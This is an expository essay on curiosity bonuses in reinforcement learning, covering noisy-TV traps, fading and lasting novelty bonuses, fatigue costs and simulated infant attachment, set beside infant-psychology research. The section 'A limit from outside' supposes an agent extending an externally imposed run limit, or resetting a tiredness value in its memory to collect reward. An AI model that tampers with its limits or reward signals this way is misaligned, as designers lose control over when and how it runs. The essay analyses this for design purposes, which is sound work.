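"Unbounded" might mean that a single reward can be arbitrarily large, that the rewards never stop, or that their total has no limit. Designers routinely control the size of the rewards, mostly for practical reasons.

One common step is reward normalisation. Raw prediction errors may be a thousand times larger in one game than in another, so Burda and colleagues divided each bonus by a running estimate of how much the agent's discounted bonus totals vary, which lets the same settings work across many games. A bonus ten times the usual size is still ten times the usual size after the division, so normalisation does not cap bonuses. It also doesn't change which of two bonuses is larger at a given moment, because it divides both by the same number. It can, however, change how large the bonus is relative to the task reward. If the running estimate follows recent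 experience closely, it shrinks as the bonuses shrink, and dividing by it makes the remaining ones larger again.

The fading of the RND bonus has a larger effect, which is visible in behaviour. Burda and colleagues trained agents in Montezuma's Revenge on the RND bonus alone. The agents' scores rose for a while, because an agent needs keys to open doors to new rooms. The scores then fell, because the agents had no reason to keep picking up the same objects once doing so had become repetitive.

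Familiar things do not all lose their novelty at the same rate. When an RND agent that also had a task reward had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often settled into repeatedly interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a rolling skull, slipped between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are hard to reach, so they stay rare in the agent's experience and remain highly novel. If so, the formula gives no value to danger itself, but a hazard the agent can survive can stay novel for longer than a safe corridor.

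A bonus that has faded can also return. In the Montezuma's Revenge experiment by Hou and colleagues, the learning-progress bonus declined as the agent finished exploring the rooms it knew, then jumped at about 20 million steps when the agent entered a region it had never seen.

Some designers regard fading as a defect. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, object that once a place has lost its novelty, an agent has no reason to go back there, even if an unopened door leads on from it. They built an agent whose bonus has two parts:

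bonus = b × min(max(α, 1), 5)

Here b is a visit-count bonus based only on the current episode. The agent keeps a memory of the states it has met in the episode, and b is small for a state that resembles many of them. The memory starts each episode empty, so a room the agent entered thousands of times in earlier episodes earns the same bonus as a new one. The multiplier α depends on the agent's whole history. It is 1 plus the number of standard deviations by which the current RND error exceeds its average.

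An error two standard deviations above average gives α = 3 and triples the bonus. An error nine standard deviations above average would give 10, but the formula clips this to 5. An error below average would give less than 1, and the formula raises it to 1. Lifelong novelty can therefore multiply the bonus by at most 5, and familiarity never reduces it below b. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues state that their bonus "does not vanish over time", as they intended.

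The bonus never runs out, so the designers have the same network learn a family of policies that weight it differently. One policy gives the bonus no weight, and the designers can switch off exploration by using that policy. A lasting bonus can be very useful when someone other than the agent decides when it applies. The agent was the first to score above zero in the game Pitfall! without human demonstrations or hand-made features, with a mean of 8,400 points.

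### A toy, a television and a wall

A small example distinguishes the size of an agent's rewards from what it pursues. Suppose an agent can look at a toy, a television or a wall. Its prediction error starts at 1 for the toy and shrinks by 10 percent with each visit, stays at 0.5 for the television, and is 0 for the wall. At every step, the agent goes to whichever will give it the largest reward next.

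An agent rewarded for prediction error starts with the toy. The rewards for its first seven visits are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.53. The eighth would be 0.48, less than the 0.5 it gets from the television, so the agent moves to the television and never leaves. Planning ahead wouldn't change this. Because the toy's rewards only fall and the television's stay constant, taking the largest reward first also gives the largest discounted total. Without discounting, the toy's rewards would add up to 10 even if the agent visited it forever, while the television gives 500 every thousand visits.

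If every reward is capped at 0.4, the toy and the television give the same reward at first, and we assume the agent stays with the toy when they tie. The toy's error is still 0.43 on the ninth visit and drops to 0.39 on the tenth, so the agent moves to the television after nine visits instead of seven. With a cap of 0.01, it would move after 44. However low the cap, the toy's error eventually falls below it, and the agent then moves to the television as long as the television's error stays above the cap.

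| Bonus | Toy, over all visits | Television, over 1,000 visits | Where the agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 10 | 500 | to the television after 7 visits to the toy |
| Prediction error, capped at 0.4 | about 7.5 | 400 | to the television after 9 visits to the toy |
| Prediction error minus correctly predicted noise | 10 | 0 | to the toy until it pays almost nothing |
| Learning progress | 1 | 0 | to the toy until it pays almost nothing |

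With learning progress as the reward, the agent gets 0.1 for its first visit to the toy, 0.09 for the second and so on. These rewards add up to 1, because the error can only fall from 1 to 0. By the fifty-first visit the reward is about 0.0005. After that, the agent has almost no preference among the toy, the television and the wall. It may still end up in front of the television by chance, but even a very small task reward would draw it away.

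The correction for noise gives the same result only if the network predicts the noise correctly. If it estimates the television's noise at 0.4 instead of 0.5, the television keeps giving a reward of 0.1. The agent then moves to the television after 22 visits to the toy and gets stuck there again.

The total reward may be unbounded even if each reward is bounded. Capping each reward mainly affects how long the agent takes to reach its final behavior, while the reward formula determines what that behavior is. An agent rewarded for prediction error still chooses to watch television when the total is finite. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, it does so even though a lifetime of watching is worth only 50.

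### An alarm that may never ring

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) calculates the best possible behaviour under each bonus, so its agents make no mistakes in pursuing it. Poor learning therefore cannot explain why the agents choose the television in such cases.

Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a choice it cannot undo. It can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display dark from then on. Or it can play, which keeps the display producing random digits and colours. The agent already knows the odds of every digit and colour, so it learns nothing from the display. It can hear the alarm whichever it chooses.

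An agent rewarded for surprise skips the inspection for every discount factor between 0 and 1. An agent with a visit-count bonus also skips it if the bonus counts over 64 steps or more, because the live display keeps producing a greater variety of observations. The count bonus is at most 1 per step, but its total over an endless run is infinite whatever the agent does.

Rewarding information gain has a different effect. The agent begins with a probability of one half that the alarm never rings, and the other half is spread over the possible delays, each half as likely as the one before. Its uncertainty is therefore two bits, and no behaviour can gain it more than that. With any discount factor below 1, an agent rewarded for information gain inspects the machine. If nothing is discounted and the run never ends, an agent that skips the inspection also gains the full two bits, because the longer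 the alarm stays silent, the less likely it is ever to ring. The bonus then no longer favours inspecting, although at any given moment an agent that skipped it might still be waiting for an alarm that will never ring.

Even when two bonuses both reward only changes in belief, their formulas can lead an agent to different choices. Viteri and colleagues give an agent four hidden coin flips and two options. It can see all four results at once, or it can see three of them one after another and never see the fourth. Information gain gives a bonus of 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. Another bonus adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the 16 possible combinations. Seeing all four results at once moves one combination from 1/16 to 1 and the other fifteen from 1/16 to 0, for a bonus of 1.875. Seeing a single flip rules out half of the remaining combinations and doubles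 the probability of the rest, for a bonus of 1 each time and 3 in total. Unless it discounts the future heavily, an agent with this second bonus chooses to see only three flips.

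## Fatigue: what ends a bout of exploration

An agent rewarded for prediction error can watch a noisy television for as long as the software runs, but a baby eventually stops. Habituation, general tiredness, distress and sleep can each end a bout of exploration, and they leave the baby in different states.

Habituation is loss of interest in one particular thing, and a new thing brings the interest back. Cao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences in habituation predict dishabituation magnitude in adults and infants*, analysed data from 1,986 infants who saw the same display several times and then a new one. On average, each repetition cut looking time by about 11 percent, so it halved after about six. The infants whose looking fell fastest tended to look longer at the new display. If general tiredness had caused most of the decline, we would expect the opposite, because tired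 infants should have little interest in the new display either.

Distress can stop a baby from exploring even when the baby is neither bored nor tired, and a distressed baby often goes to a caregiver. Sleep also pauses exploration. Kidd and colleagues excluded one baby who fussed and one who fell asleep, so their U-shaped curve describes babies who stayed awake and reasonably content.

### Tired or just bored

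The three-box experiment gives a rough measure of how infants tire over a session. It had 32 displays, and each further display multiplied an infant's chance of looking away by about 1.03, so by the last display the chance was about 2.5 times as high as at the first. A baby who started with a 10 percent chance of looking away at each event would have about a 25 percent chance by the last display, and the average look would have shrunk from ten events to four, or from 20 seconds to 8.

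Kidd and colleagues think this probably reflects fatigue. They describe it as small compared with the effect of surprise, which is true of any single display, but over the whole session it adds up to the same effect as a rise of more than three standard deviations in squared surprise.

The single-box experiment had more displays (42), so it should have tired infants at least as much. But when the researchers added the same term to that experiment's regression, it did not improve the fit enough for them to keep it. The effect may have been too weak to detect, or the three-box displays may have been more tiring to watch.

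Even in the three-box experiment, infants may have been bored rather than tired. Every display had new boxes and objects, so they could not have habituated to any one object over the session, but they could have grown bored with things popping out of boxes. An experimenter could test this by ending the session with something completely different, because bored infants should regain interest while tired ones should not.

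The regression also cannot show whether tiredness changes what infants like to look at, for example by making them prefer simpler displays. It has one term for the number of displays and others for surprise, but none for the two in combination. In the model, each additional display therefore raises the chance of looking away by the same proportion, whether the next event is predictable or surprising.

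### Sleep and what infants remember

Sleep interrupts exploration, but infants may need it to keep what they have learned. In *Timely sleep facilitates declarative memory consolidation in infants*, Seehagen, Konrad and colleagues (2015) showed 6- and 12-month-olds a series of actions with a puppet, beginning with removing its mitten. One group napped for at least half an hour within the next four hours, and another did not. The researchers later gave the infants the puppet and counted how many of the actions they copied. They also tested a control group that had not seen the actions, to measure how often infants perform them by chance.

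| Time of test | Nap | No long nap | Had not seen the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 hours | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| After 24 hours | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

Only the infants who had napped did reliably better than the control group. The difference between infants who napped and those who didn't was statistically significant after 24 hours (p = 0.026) but not after 4 (p = 0.18). By the 24-hour test all the infants had slept through a night, so a night's sleep did not seem to make up for the missed nap. Seehagen and colleagues suggest that an infant's brain has a small temporary store for new memories. During a long stretch awake, new experiences may push out earlier memories before sleep can make them last.

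The infants who had missed their nap handled the puppet for about as long as those who had napped. So in this experiment, sleep affected what infants remembered about an object but apparently not how much it interested them.

The timing of a nap may matter as well. In *Nap timing makes a difference*, DeMasi, Horger and colleagues (2021) trained 29 newly walking infants to get through a low nylon tunnel to a caregiver. All of them napped, some within 30 minutes of training and others four hours after it. At a retest six hours after training, the infants who had napped early needed fewer prompts and solved the problem faster than those who had napped late. The early nappers had probably been awake for longer by then, so alertness is an unlikely explanation.

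Older children seem to depend less on a nap. In *Sleep and Selective Memory Consolidation in Infants*, Hermesch, Seehagen and colleagues (2025) showed 68 children aged 15 or 24 months how to assemble two toys and tested them a day later. Children who stayed awake for at least four hours after the demonstration also remembered the actions, and those who napped did not do significantly better. The task may have been too easy to show a difference at 24 months, because children that age copied an average of about 2.75 of the three actions. When the researchers added 69 children who had watched the demonstration on video, they found a small benefit of napping (p = 0.034).

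Bastian, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep forms flexible context representations in toddlers*, found a narrower benefit. They let 28 toddlers play in two rooms and then had them either nap or stay awake for about 90 minutes. Each child did both, on separate occasions and with different rooms. Afterwards the children hid puppets in both rooms and went back five minutes later to find them. After a nap, they were less likely to look in the container that was correct in the other room, but they didn't find more puppets overall. Children who had played more with the toys particular to each room made fewer of these mistakes, but only if they had napped. This last result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating.

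If sleep helps infants remember what they learn while exploring, it is part of learning as well as a limit on exploration. A program has less need for such a pause because it can store its observations exactly and train on them whenever its designers choose.

### Curiosity that stops when it has an answer

A bonus that fades with familiarity, such as RND, works something like habituation. But nothing builds up from one room to the next that lowers the agent's bonus for new rooms in general.

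Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, propose a different stopping point. Specific curiosity is the wish to know one particular thing, such as how a dark stain got onto a wall in a detective story. A curious person acts to find the answer and stops wanting it once they have it, though a distraction can also end the wish. People seek out things that will make them curious, such as mystery novels, and over time they develop lasting preferences for some kinds of question.

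Ady and colleagues call the second of these properties "cessation when satisfied". A reader who has found out about the stain does not keep rereading that page, whereas an animal that gets food by pressing a lever keeps pressing it. Ady and colleagues found little research that tests whether curiosity ends this way. In one such experiment, people who saw a blurred picture followed by the sharp version reported less curiosity than people who saw only the blurred one.

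An answer doesn't necessarily make someone less curious about other things, though. In another experiment, people who had been curious about one trivia question were more likely to be curious about the next, whether or not they had learned the first answer. Ady and colleagues count curiosity about the second question as a new instance of curiosity. If curiosity were tiring, we would expect people to be less curious about the second question after being curious about the first.

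They built a simple agent to show how some of these properties could work together. It moved around an 11 by 11 grid whose centre square stood for a bookshop. Whenever the agent entered the bookshop, the program picked one of nine squares near the top of the grid as the location of the answer. The agent then took a direct route there, because each step before it arrived carried a temporary penalty of 1. When the agent arrived, the program deleted the target and the penalties. Without this deletion, the agent would have stayed at its first target indefinitely, because staying there carried no further penalty.

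The agent also learned to value the squares it passed through while it was curious. After 5,000 steps, the bookshop, where its questions arose, had the highest value on the grid, and the squares where it had found answers still had values close to zero. The agent had learned to return to the bookshop, much as a reader does for another novel.

This is a demonstration more than a working method. The agent had a perfect map, the program set when it would be curious and where it would find the answer, and no task reward competed with its curiosity. The agent also depended on passing near the bookshop regularly. In the original grid, an agent that went off the top reappeared in the middle of the bottom row, directly below the bookshop. When Ady and colleagues made the grid much wider and removed this return point, the agent visited the bookshop only twice in one run. It spent most of that run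 among squares that had gained value on the way to an earlier target.

Finding an answer ends one search, but the agent can start another immediately. Nothing in its design makes searching less attractive with repetition.

### A cost that builds up

We can see what tiredness would add by returning to the agent that chooses among a toy, a television and a wall. It is rewarded for prediction error, so after seven visits to the toy it moves to the television and stays there, receiving a reward of 0.5 per step. Suppose it can now also rest, for a reward of zero.

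Suppose each step of looking carries a penalty of 0.3. The net reward is then 0.2 for the television, about 0.18 for the toy and −0.3 for the wall. The agent still moves to the television after seven visits to the toy and never leaves, because the penalty is the same whatever it looks at. A constant penalty changes the outcome only if it is large enough to make resting better than looking. With a penalty of 0.6 a step, for example, the agent would visit the toy five times and then rest permanently.

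A penalty that grows has a different effect. If it starts at zero and rises by 0.01 with each step of looking, a rested agent that has already learned most of what it can from the toy will watch the television for 50 steps. It then leaves, because its net reward was 0.01 on the fiftieth step and would be zero on the next.

Suppose the agent then rests until its fatigue penalty is back to zero. The television again gives a reward of 0.5 and the toy still gives less, so the agent goes back to the television. If it could cut its rest short, it would return after a single step. This kind of fatigue limits how long the agent watches at a stretch, but it doesn't make the agent prefer anything else to the television.

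A rising cost can also come from a more general theory. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed in the 2010s, reward depends on the state of the body. The body has a set point for each quantity it regulates, such as temperature or water. The drive, D, measures how far the body is from its set points, and

reward = D(before) − D(after)

Anything that moves the body closer to its set points is rewarding, and anything that moves it further away is punishing. The same change matters more when the body is further from its set points, so a glass of water is very rewarding to a very thirsty animal and only slightly rewarding to one that has almost had enough.

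To apply this to tiredness, let x be the number of steps of rest the agent needs to recover fully, and let D = 0.005x². One more step of looking raises x by 1 and costs

0.005(x + 1)² − 0.005x² = 0.01x + 0.005

This penalty also rises by 0.01 a step. But rest now brings a reward too, because each step of rest lowers D, which is worth 0.01x − 0.005. After 26 steps at the television, another step there would be worth 0.235, and a step of rest would be worth 0.255. An agent that compares these values stops after about half as many steps as in its earlier bout.

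Without discounting, the penalties for tiring and the rewards for recovering cancel out over a full cycle, because D ends where it began. The agent keeps a net reward of 0.5 for every step it spent at the television. With discounting, the penalties outweigh the rewards for recovering because they come first. Keramati and Gutkin use this effect to show that an agent with only the homeostatic reward does best by keeping its body close to the set points.

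Interest in a place can also recover in an agent that doesn't tire. Ady and colleagues describe Dyna-Q+, an agent Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, whose bonus for a state grows with the time since the agent last visited it. The bonus encourages the agent to check whether anything there has changed. This recovery depends on how long the agent has been away from that place, whereas rest restores a tired agent's interest in everything at once.

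### A limit from outside

Designers can also end an agent's run after a fixed number of steps or amount of computation. A limit of 50 steps produces the same behaviour at the television as the rising penalty, as long as the agent cannot affect the limit.

The rising penalty and the outside limit differ if the agent can affect when the bout ends. With the rising penalty, a fifty-first step is worth nothing to the agent, so at that point it has no reason to extend the bout. With the outside limit, the next step is still worth 0.5 and another hundred would be worth 50 before discounting, so an agent that understood the limit and could extend it would have a reason to do so.

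This reason depends on how the designers count reward. If they count only the first 50 steps, the agent gains nothing by extending the run. An agent may also have no way to change the limit, as when it can only press the buttons of a video game.

An internal penalty can give a capable agent a similar reason to interfere. If tiredness is a number in memory that the agent can change, setting it to zero works as well as resting. Under the homeostatic reward, an agent that cleared 50 steps of built-up tiredness would earn 12.5, as much as it would from 25 steps of television with no penalty. Adults do something a little like this when they drink coffee to stay awake, but the baby who fell asleep in the laboratory could not.

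Designers can also limit individual plans. Ady and colleagues mention programs that drop a plan if it has not reached its goal in a reasonable time. This is more like losing patience with one goal than getting tired, because the agent can start another plan immediately.

### When distant things cost more effort

So far every option has required the same effort. Suppose instead that the agent can visit something mildly interesting two steps away, for a bonus of 3, or something more interesting ten steps away, for a bonus of 5. To keep the sums simple, assume that the effort per step stays the same during a trip.

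| Cost per step | Near target | Distant target | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | goes to the distant target |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.0 | goes to the distant target |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 2.0 | goes to the near target |
| 1.6 | −0.2 | −11.0 | rests |

The agent chooses the near target over the distant one when the penalty per step exceeds 0.25. The constant penalty of 0.3, which made no difference in the television example, is therefore enough to change the agent's choice here. If the penalty rises as the agent tires, a rested agent goes to the distant target and a moderately tired one goes to the near target, even though neither bonus has changed.

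Over a longer period, the effect depends on how well the agent recovers. If it always rests fully, it can start each bout with the distant target and leave the near one for later. If it never recovers enough to bring the cost below 0.25, it won't go to the distant target as long as the near one still yields 3. A penalty for computing can work the same way when some things take more computing to explore than others, because it gives the agent a reason to choose those that take less.

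Infants may make similar choices, since crawling across a room takes more effort than reaching for the nearest toy. The hidden-object experiments couldn't test this, because everything the infants could watch appeared on a single screen about 23 inches away.

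## Attachment: exploring or returning to the caregiver

Crawling across a room takes effort and moves a baby further from the person who can help if something goes wrong. In the 1960s the psychologist Mary Ainsworth designed the Strange Situation, a twenty-minute laboratory procedure, to see how infants balance exploring against staying close to their caregiver.

### Twenty minutes in a strange room

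*Individual Differences in Strange-Situational Behaviour of One-Year-Olds* (Ainsworth, Bell and Stayton, 1969) describes a room with a clear floor nine feet square. Toys were at one end, and two chairs, one for the mother and one for a stranger, were nearer the other end. The mother put the baby down between the chairs, and the baby was free to move. Most episodes lasted three minutes, and every baby went through them in the same order.

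| Episode | Who is with the baby | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mother | they arrive in the room |
| 2 | mother | she sits and does not join in while the baby plays |
| 3 | mother and stranger | the stranger sits quietly, talks to the mother, then offers the baby a toy |
| 4 | stranger | the mother has slipped out |
| 5 | mother | she returns and encourages the baby to play again |
| 6 | nobody | she says "bye-bye" and leaves |
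| 7 | stranger | the stranger returns and comforts the baby if necessary |
| 8 | mother | she returns, and the procedure ends |

*Attachment, Exploration, and Separation* (Ainsworth and Bell, 1970) describes a study of 56 infants aged 49 to 51 weeks. Observers behind a one-way window recorded what each baby did in every 15-second interval. Overall, the babies explored more when their mother was there. When she left, they cried more and searched for her. When she came back, they tried to get close to her and stay in contact.

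The mother acted as a secure base, and her presence seems to have lengthened exploration. At home, babies with a good secure base went out of their mother's sight to explore, came back from time to time, and often wanted to be back on the floor after a few moments in her arms.

The episodes always came in the same order, so some of the drop in exploration could be boredom with the toys. In the most common subgroup, about 40 percent of the sample, babies played less when the stranger came in and explored very little from then on, even after their mother returned. But other babies kept exploring the same toys at a fairly high level through all the episodes, so not every baby had grown bored with them. Boredom also doesn't explain why babies cried and went to the door.

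Some babies kept exploring after their mother left, unlike the average baby. Some of these babies showed little or no distress when she left, although they did search for her, especially when they were alone.

### Sensitive caregivers or easily upset babies

Ainsworth and colleagues sorted the babies into three groups, mainly by what they did when their mother returned. Group A ignored or avoided her. Group B went to her or tried to interact with her. Group C mostly wanted contact but also resisted it angrily, and some were too passive to seek it. Psychologists now call these patterns insecure-avoidant, secure and insecure-ambivalent (or anxious), and have added a fourth, disorganized.

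Ainsworth thought the differences between the groups came largely from how mothers had treated their babies. Jerome Kagan, who proposed the discrepancy hypothesis, objected that they might instead reflect temperament, particularly an inborn tendency to become upset by separation. *Attachment and Temperament* (2022) describes this disagreement.

The crying in the original sample is evidence against a simple version of Kagan's objection. Some secure babies hardly cried, much like the avoidant ones, and a few others cried about as much as group C from the second separation on. So a tendency to get upset doesn't by itself determine whether a baby is secure, though it could affect how a secure or insecure baby behaves.

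Researchers have since extensively studied caregivers' sensitivity, meaning how well they notice a child's signals, interpret them correctly, and respond quickly and appropriately. *Annual Research Review* (Nivison, Fearon and colleagues, 2026), a review of earlier meta-analyses, reports a correlation of 0.25 between sensitivity and secure attachment, based on 253 studies with a combined sample of 37,444. *Maternal and paternal sensitivity* (2024) reports the same correlation, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.28. The two analyses probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analyses would be.

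With a correlation of 0.25, caregiver sensitivity accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in infants' attachment security. If half of all caregivers were sensitive and half of all infants secure, 62.5 percent of infants with sensitive caregivers would be secure, compared with 37.5 percent of the others. The remaining 94 percent of the variation includes errors in measuring sensitivity and attachment, so temperament can't explain all of it.

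The correlation doesn't show what causes what, either, since a calm baby may be easier to respond to sensitively. Measuring caregivers before measuring attachment helps a little. *The longitudinal and concurrent relationship between caregiver sensitivity and preschool attachment* combines three such studies and finds that caregivers of secure preschoolers had scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on sensitivity (confidence interval 0.17 to 0.75). But another study that controlled for birthweight and for family income and education found no significant difference.

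Van Rosmalen (2015) notes in *From security to attachment* that not all research has supported the claim that sensitivity is the most important influence on how babies behave in the Strange Situation. She also reports that Ainsworth came to regret that researchers often used the procedure as a shortcut, without observing the babies at home.

### A simulated infant in ten cells

Researchers can't assign babies to harsh parents, but they can do this in a simulation. In *Simulating variation in infant-caregiver attachment using reinforcement learning*, Zhou, Doyle and colleagues (2025) put an infant agent in a row of ten cells numbered 0 to 9. The caregiver stays in cell 0. At each step the infant can move left, move right or stay still.

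The infant starts out happy in cell 0. While it is happy, it gets an exploration reward that grows with distance from the caregiver, but the probability of meeting a hazard grows too. A hazard makes the infant distressed. It then gets no exploration reward, and it pays a penalty that grows the longer the distress lasts. At every step it has a fixed probability of calming down by itself, which represents its ability to regulate its emotions. It can also return to the caregiver, who follows one of three policies:

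- The comforting caregiver always comforts the infant, which ends its distress.
- The inconsistent caregiver comforts it with a probability of 10 percent per step and otherwise ignores it.
- The punishing caregiver always punishes it, which makes it distressed or keeps it distressed.

The total reward has an environmental part and a social part:

environmental reward = β · E(x) if happy, or (1 − β) · D(d) if distressed

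social reward in cell 0 = 1 if distressed and comforted, −1 if punished, 0 otherwise

total reward = α × environmental reward + (1 − α) × social reward

x is the infant's cell, and d is the number of steps the infant has been distressed. E is the exploration reward, and D is the distress penalty, a negative number. β is the weight on exploration relative to distress, and α is the weight on both relative to the caregiver's treatment of the infant. The social reward is zero in every cell except cell 0.

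Exploration reward and hazard have the same formula, scaled so that the maximum is 1:

E(x) = h(x) = (x + e^(0.4x)) / (9 + e^3.6)

For cell 5 this gives (5 + 7.39) / (9 + 36.60) = 12.39 / 45.60, or about 0.27. The infant gets 27 percent of the maximum exploration reward there and has a 27 percent chance of meeting a hazard at each step.

| Cell | Exploration reward and hazard | Average happy steps before a hazard |
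|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 18.3 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| 7 | 0.51 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Without the distressed state, the infant would have no reason to go back to the caregiver. Comfort rewards only a distressed infant, and a happy one gets only the small exploration reward in cell 0. The best policy would be to move right nine times and stay in cell 9. No other policy could put the infant in a better cell at any step, so this holds however much the infant discounts future rewards.

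### What distress costs

The distress penalty starts small and then rises steeply:

D(d) = −(d + e^(0.2d)) / (30 + e^6)

The penalty for distress is 0.04 per step after 10 steps, rises to 0.17 after 20, and stays at 1 from the thirtieth step on, so a long bout is penalized far more heavily than a short one.

We can use these formulas to estimate what an infant should do if it has to calm down without help. We assume that it weighs exploration and distress equally, stays in one cell, and does not discount future rewards. In cell 5 it expects 3.7 happy steps with a reward of 0.27 each, which comes to 1. In cell 9 it expects one happy step with a reward of 1. The total is the same in every cell because the reward per step rises with distance exactly as fast as the hazard of becoming distressed.

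The best distance then depends on whether the infant loses more or less than 1 per bout of distress. An infant with a 20 percent chance of calming down at each step is distressed for five steps on average and loses about 0.1 per bout. It gains from each round of exploration and distress, so it should go far out and fit in as many rounds as it can.

An infant with a 2 percent chance of calming down at each step stays distressed for 50 steps on average. It has a 55 percent chance of still being distressed after 30 steps, and if it is, it loses 1 per step for another 50 steps on average. It loses about 31 in total per bout of distress. Because it loses far more from each round than it gains, it should stay where hazards are rare. It would break even if its chance of calming down were about 10 percent per step.

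With a comforting caregiver at home, an infant at cell 5 can return in five steps, losing less than 0.1 to distress on the way. An infant that is poor at calming itself can then explore without losing much, because a short trip back to the caregiver replaces a loss of about 31.

### The patterns that emerged

Zhou and colleagues let the infant learn by trial and error over 10,000 episodes of 500 steps each. In their first experiment, they paired each of the three caregivers with nine levels of self-regulation, from 2 to 20 percent per step, and kept both weights at 0.5. They ran every combination ten times.

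The infants fell into two groups, split at a self-regulation level of about 9 percent, close to the break-even point above. Infants above that level mostly ignored the caregiver. They stayed between cells 5 and 9 whether they were happy or distressed, and whichever caregiver they had. When distressed, they waited there until they had calmed down.

Below that level, the infants' behavior depended on the caregiver. Infants with a comforting caregiver explored and returned when distressed, which Zhou and colleagues identify with secure attachment. Infants with an inconsistent caregiver behaved similarly but had to wait beside the caregiver an average of ten steps for comfort. The researchers compare them to anxious babies. Infants with a punishing caregiver avoided cell 0 when distressed and explored cautiously when happy, and the researchers compare them to avoidant babies.

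The last comparison fits only in part. The avoidant babies in Ainsworth and colleagues' sample kept away from their mothers, but they explored at a fairly high level throughout, more like the simulated infants with good self-regulation. Simulated infants with different caregivers also sometimes had the same average position, so even in a world of ten cells, an observer who knew only where an infant spent its time could not always tell how its caregiver had treated it.

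An earlier version of the model shows how much the infant's behavior depends on the penalty for distress. *Simulating Infant's Decision Tradeoffs Between Attachment and Exploration Using Reinforcement Learning Models* (Zhou, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) set the penalty at a constant 0.3 per step. The exploration reward rose by 0.1 per cell and the hazard by about 1 percentage point per cell, and the infant had a 4 percent chance of calming down at each step. With a punishing caregiver, this infant settled around cells 7 and 8, where it spent most of its time distressed.

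The same arithmetic explains the difference. In the earlier version, a happy spell added about 10 in any cell away from the caregiver, while a bout of distress lasted 25 steps on average and took away 7.5. The infant still gained from each round, so it went far from the caregiver. In the later version, an infant with the same 4 percent chance would lose at least seven times as much in a bout of distress as it gained in a happy spell. A punishing caregiver can therefore produce a bold infant or a timid one, depending on how heavily the designers penalize long distress.

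The earlier version also produced nothing like anxious attachment. Its inconsistent caregiver gave comfort half the time, so a distressed infant waited only about two steps for comfort and behaved much like an infant with a comforting caregiver.

### Vulnerability or pleasure in company

In their second experiment, Zhou and colleagues set the weights α and β each to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 and combined these values with all three caregivers and two levels of self-regulation, 2 and 20 percent.

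Raising β from 0.2 to 0.8, which puts more weight on exploration and less on distress, moved most infants further from the caregiver in both emotional states. At the lowest β, infants with poor self-regulation and an inconsistent caregiver always stayed close to cell 0 because no possible exploration reward outweighed the risk.

Changing α from 0.2 to 0.8 had no clear effect on where infants went. This change was just as large in relative terms, taking the ratio of environmental to social reward from 1:4 to 4:1. Zhou and colleagues conclude that environmental rewards may dominate the infants' decisions.

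Their equations suggest why. Away from cell 0, α multiplies the exploration reward and the distress penalty by the same number, so it cannot change the balance between them. In cell 0, comfort gives a distressed infant a social reward and also ends the distress. If the social reward is made smaller, ending the distress is still usually enough to make the trip worthwhile.

In this model, the infant seems to return more because it is vulnerable than because it enjoys company. Rewarding a curious agent for being comforted might therefore do little to make it return to a person. The agent would need some condition that gets worse while it is away, that the person can relieve, and that it is poor at relieving on its own, because the infants that were good at this ignored the caregiver.

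Zhou and colleagues warn that their environment is far removed from the real world and that other design choices could lead to other conclusions. The weight β also makes an infant both keener to explore and less sensitive to distress, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Finally, the model gives a happy infant no social reward for being next to its caregiver. It can therefore show that the reward for being comforted matters little, but not whether enjoying the caregiver's presence would keep an infant close.

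The exploration reward is also not a true curiosity bonus, because it does not depend on novelty. Cell 9 gives the same reward on the thousandth step as on the first. With a visit-count bonus, the reward in cell 9 would shrink as the infant stayed there, so even without distress the infant would move on to cells it knew less well. We therefore can't use the simulation's average distances to predict where an agent with a fading bonus would go, although it would still have the same reason to come home when distressed.

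### A reward for staying close

*Does Infantile Attachment Require Intrinsic Reward?* (Zhou et al., 2024) looked more directly at the caregiver's company by comparing two groups of simulated infants in a similar row of cells. One group got a built-in reward for staying close to the caregiver, while the other got rewards only from what the caregiver and the environment did to it.

The second group also developed attachment-like behaviour, so a built-in reward for closeness was not necessary. Adding one made the infants' overall behaviour more realistic in some ways but distorted the differences between subgroups. These preliminary results show only that attachment-like behaviour can arise without such a reward, and real infants may still have one.

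The distinction matters to a designer because the two rewards give an agent different reasons to come back. A constant reward for closeness competes with exploration at every step. If the agent received a closeness reward of 0.3 per step in cell 0 and none elsewhere, and could not become distressed, it would still prefer cell 9, where exploration brings 1. If the closeness reward were 2, it would never leave cell 0. Distress instead removes the exploration reward for a while, so the same agent can prefer cell 5 when it is happy and cell 0 when it is distressed.

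### Robots that call for comfort

In the simulation by Zhou and colleagues, hazards distress the infant, but in some robots novelty itself produces something like distress. In *Eliciting caregiving behaviour in dyadic human-robot attachment-like interactions*, Hiolle, Cañamero and colleagues let a Sony AIBO robot dog explore a children's play mat. When it had too many new perceptions, its arousal rose and it called for a human caregiver's attention. The person could then calm it by comforting it.

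This robot is closer to the infants in Kidd and colleagues' experiments, who tended to look away from very surprising events. It has a reason to explore new things and a limit on how many it can take in, and a person can affect how soon it recovers.

Hiolle and colleagues gave a robot two profiles, one of them "needy". They found that adults recognised both profiles, but preferred the needy robot, gave it more care and showed more positive feeling when interacting with it. These findings are about people, though, and the extra care doesn't necessarily mean the robot learned more.

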